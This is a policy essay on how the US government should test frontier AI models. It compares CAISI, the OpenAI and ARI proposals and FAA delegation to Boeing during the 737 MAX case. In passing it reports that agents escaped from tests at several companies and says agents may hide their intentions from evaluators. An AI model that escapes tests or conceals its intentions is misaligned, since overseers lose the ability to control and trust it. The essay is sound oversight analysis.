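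OpenAI adds a deadline set by law. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. De Mooy's time limit also ends in release by default, but she would let the government block the release under a stated legal power. OpenAI's version makes the safety check depend on CAISI's budget, which developers can lobby Congress over. It would also reward developers for cooperating slowly, unless the clock started only when CAISI had everything it needed. A better rule would allow one extension for a published reason and stop the clock whenever the developer caused the delay.

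The compulsory stage has no starting date, and somebody would have to decide that CAISI was ready. Hassabis's plan has the same weakness.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has listed six minimum conditions for any federal law. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop it. The conditions are:

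- Developers may advise on safety standards but must not be the only ones to set them.
- The standards must be compulsory, and the government must have the final say on them and penalise violations.
- Models must pass a substantive evaluation before release, evaluation must continue afterwards, and the results must be public.
- In the most serious cases, a fair and clearly defined procedure must exist for restricting or stopping a model.
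- Someone independent must verify compliance. The government would do this at first and could hand the work to approved private firms as a market developed.
- A federal law may displace state laws only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

| | Who sets the test | Is it compulsory? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | NSA and other security agencies | No | Not under the order |
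| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI is ready | No |
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency | Yes | Yes, from the first day |
| ARI's conditions | Government, with advice from developers and others | Yes | Yes, in the most serious cases |

OpenAI and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to block models before it has the skill to judge them. OpenAI's caution is reasonable, since an inexperienced agency might hold back a harmless model for months. But the FAA has two powers. It certifies each new type of aircraft before it flies, which takes years, and it can ground an aircraft that has proved dangerous, which may take a day. An AI agency could start with an emergency power like grounding and add routine approval as it hired staff.

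The government can also block models without giving CAISI the power to do so. In June, it used export controls to take Anthropic's most powerful models off the market, and ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. A law would at least specify who may give such an order and what evidence they need.

### What only a government can do

A government can make testing compulsory for every developer, including those with something to hide. It can also demand documents, fine a company for lying, and order a dangerous model off the market. Voluntary bodies have none of these powers, and even FINRA relies on government authority when it punishes a broker.

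Governments also have classified information that they cannot share with companies. Testers can't tell whether a model would give useful help with a nuclear weapon unless they know which of its answers are correct, and most of those facts are secret. OpenAI lists access to classified intelligence and secure computers among the government abilities that private companies cannot reproduce. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of finding out whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, and a private tester could not recognise such a leak.

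The third advantage is public accountability, though it works slowly. When CAISI fell silent, members of Congress asked why, and Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary about its lack of a permanent director. In November voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several incoming committee chairs have promised investigations. Voters will have no comparable way to change a standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

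### Pay, speed and the narrow view of risk

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI struggles to recruit testers because they could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants an organisation that can attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty". More funding would help, and both parties seem willing to provide some. FedScoop reported that a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would provide $20 million a year for CAISI. Obernolte thinks CAISI will need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the right amount was.

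Whether CAISI could keep up with the developers depends on what a review involves. If the five companies that have agreements with it each released a new model every two months, and each model needed a 30-day review, CAISI would be reviewing two or three models at any time. It would have about 12 people for each if its staff did nothing else, but they also have to write guidelines and evaluate foreign models. METR's study of Anthropic's research answered one question and took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. A team of 12 could test a model for known dangers in a month, but it could hardly examine the whole company as well.

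The focus on security is a choice. CAISI is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name. OpenAI and ARI would both add loss of control over AI systems, and its omission looks odd after a summer in which agents escaped from tests at several companies. Job losses, discrimination and the effects of chatbots on children are even further from CAISI's work, and other agencies would have to cover them.

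### Three directors in four months

The administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI in April 2026, but replaced him before he had finished onboarding. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

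His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official then said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim from the start. In April, however, the department had introduced Fall as the "next Director". Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining head of NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

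A government may have a good reason to keep a developer's former employee away from decisions about that developer. It could require the person to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the company for two years, and apply the same rule to people from Google or OpenAI. If the Post's account is right, nobody applied such a rule to Burns, who had also worked at OpenAI. The objection concerned Anthropic, the one company the administration was fighting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In August a federal court ordered the designation removed.

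In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), people involved in the June shutdown of Anthropic's models blamed it partly on personal clashes between company and government negotiators, while a White House official said "our hands were tied". The government may well have had real security concerns, but a developer that expects personal relations to decide its case will spend its effort on those relations.

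CAISI has had little protection from White House interference. In May it announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but within days the White House had it delete the notice because the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order, Gold reported. CAISI also had to stop speaking to the public and stay away from meetings with other agencies. By November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people thought this might bring CAISI more influence and money, but critics feared that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry.

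This is strong evidence against giving a body as exposed as today's CAISI the power to block models. It is weaker evidence against government testing in general, because no law fixes CAISI's duties, protects its staff or requires it to publish.

### How the FAA let Boeing check Boeing

The FAA has those legal foundations and far more experience, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and the law lets it delegate the work. Since 2009 a unit inside Boeing, staffed by people Boeing pays, has checked many of the company's own designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers who reported to it directly, but under the new system Boeing picked them and they reported through its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

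The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after about five years of work. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without pilot input and relied on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft. False sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

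The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of U.S. and foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that during certification the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's safety assessment was adequate. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that MCAS had attracted little attention because Boeing initially presented it as a modification of an existing system. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing in 2016 but did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

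The House transportation committee's September 2020 report focused on conflicts of interest. Years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew this and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in such roles said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

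Some inquiries blamed delegation, but an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA could not do without it. American aviation had an excellent safety record under delegation. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone in government could, but their knowledge did not help the FAA when the company did not share it.

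A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individuals who carry out delegated work and to give them a direct contact in the agency. Companies face penalties if their managers interfere with these individuals. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems like MCAS, including later changes to those systems. The FAA may not delegate approval of a new and critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

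The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it returned part of that job to Boeing in September 2025. An expert panel set up under the new law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the inspectors it employs, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for example through pay.

### What a public regulator must keep for itself

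An FAA-style regulator for AI would face even more pressure to delegate than the FAA does. Its staff would be small, developers' safety teams would know far more about each model, and it could not spend five years certifying a model that its developer will replace within months. Any realistic plan would therefore probably involve delegating to these teams or to licensed private verifiers. The 737 MAX case suggests which decisions the regulator should keep.

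An FAA-style regulator would need a way to decide which changes to a model are significant. Boeing's description of MCAS as a modification determined how closely the FAA looked at it. A developer could similarly describe a model as a minor update even though further training had made it much better at hacking. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for re-evaluating new versions. This is sensible, but the regulator would have to run its own quick test to check whether a version crosses them.

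The regulator should also set the pass mark and test the newest and most dangerous abilities itself. Delegation works best for checks with settled methods, such as confirming that a company's filters are running on the released version. Nobody has a settled method for judging whether an agent is hiding its intentions, so the regulator should not delegate that test to the agent's developer.

People who do delegated work need to be able to report directly to the regulator, and the regulator should choose or at least approve them. The regulator also needs the raw records, because a company's summary may leave out a simulator test that went badly. In the gravest cases, the regulator must make the release decision itself. All of this requires many experts of its own. At the FAA's Boeing office, one official oversaw more than 30 delegated employees, and an office with so few staff will mostly approve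 what it receives.

### Conflicts of interest inside public bodies

Government testers also have conflicts of interest, partly because they depend on developers for access. CAISI and UK AISI, like METR, see unreleased models only because developers let them, and a developer could respond to a harsh public report by withholding early access to its next model. UK AISI reported in its review of 2025 that it also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data. It has nevertheless kept publishing unwelcome findings. A legal right of access would almost entirely remove the conflict over access, but a private auditor with that right would still want to be hired again.

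The government's need for expertise creates another conflict of interest. Tours of duty, which both Kratsios and OpenAI recommend, would bring people with current knowledge into government for a year or two and then send them back to the companies they had tested. A waiting period before they return would help, but a long one would discourage the people the programme is meant to attract.

Lobbying affects the rules themselves. A rejected draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final figure was 30, much closer to the industry's request. The law firm Pillsbury also noted reports that officials had edited the order to meet industry concerns. Thirty days may still be a sensible limit, and listening to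 the companies is part of making good rules. But the order directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* had already warned that a review designed jointly with the companies under review would not be independent.

CAISI's instructions also contain a conflict. The agency must test American companies' products while serving as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, defending those companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping the United States dominate international standards. Finding that a leading American model is dangerous would make it harder to defend the companies abroad and to secure American dominance in standards. The FAA had to both promote aviation and keep it safe until 1996, when, after a fatal crash, Congress removed its duty to promote the industry.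 Congress could separate CAISI's jobs in the same way.

The government also buys AI models, which gives it a conflict of interest. A regulator might hesitate to criticise a model that the armed forces depend on, or might treat a useful safeguard as an obstacle, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's safeguards. Industry bodies face this conflict only through the government contracts their members hope to win.

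Public bodies have much smaller financial conflicts of interest than developers or industry-funded bodies. A CAISI employee earns the same whether a model passes or fails, while a developer loses revenue for every week of delay, and the members of an industry-funded body can vote on its budget. Public bodies have larger political conflicts, because one administration can silence its testers, replace their director and shut down a company's models within a few months. Competing developers would find it hard to agree on such drastic steps.

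A fixed term for CAISI's director would be the usual protection, but presidents can now dismiss even the heads of independent agencies at will. A legal duty to publish may therefore protect the testers better. The law could require CAISI to report the outcome of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, with only dangerous details removed. A president could still replace the director, but Congress, the developer and the press would easily see that a report was missing.
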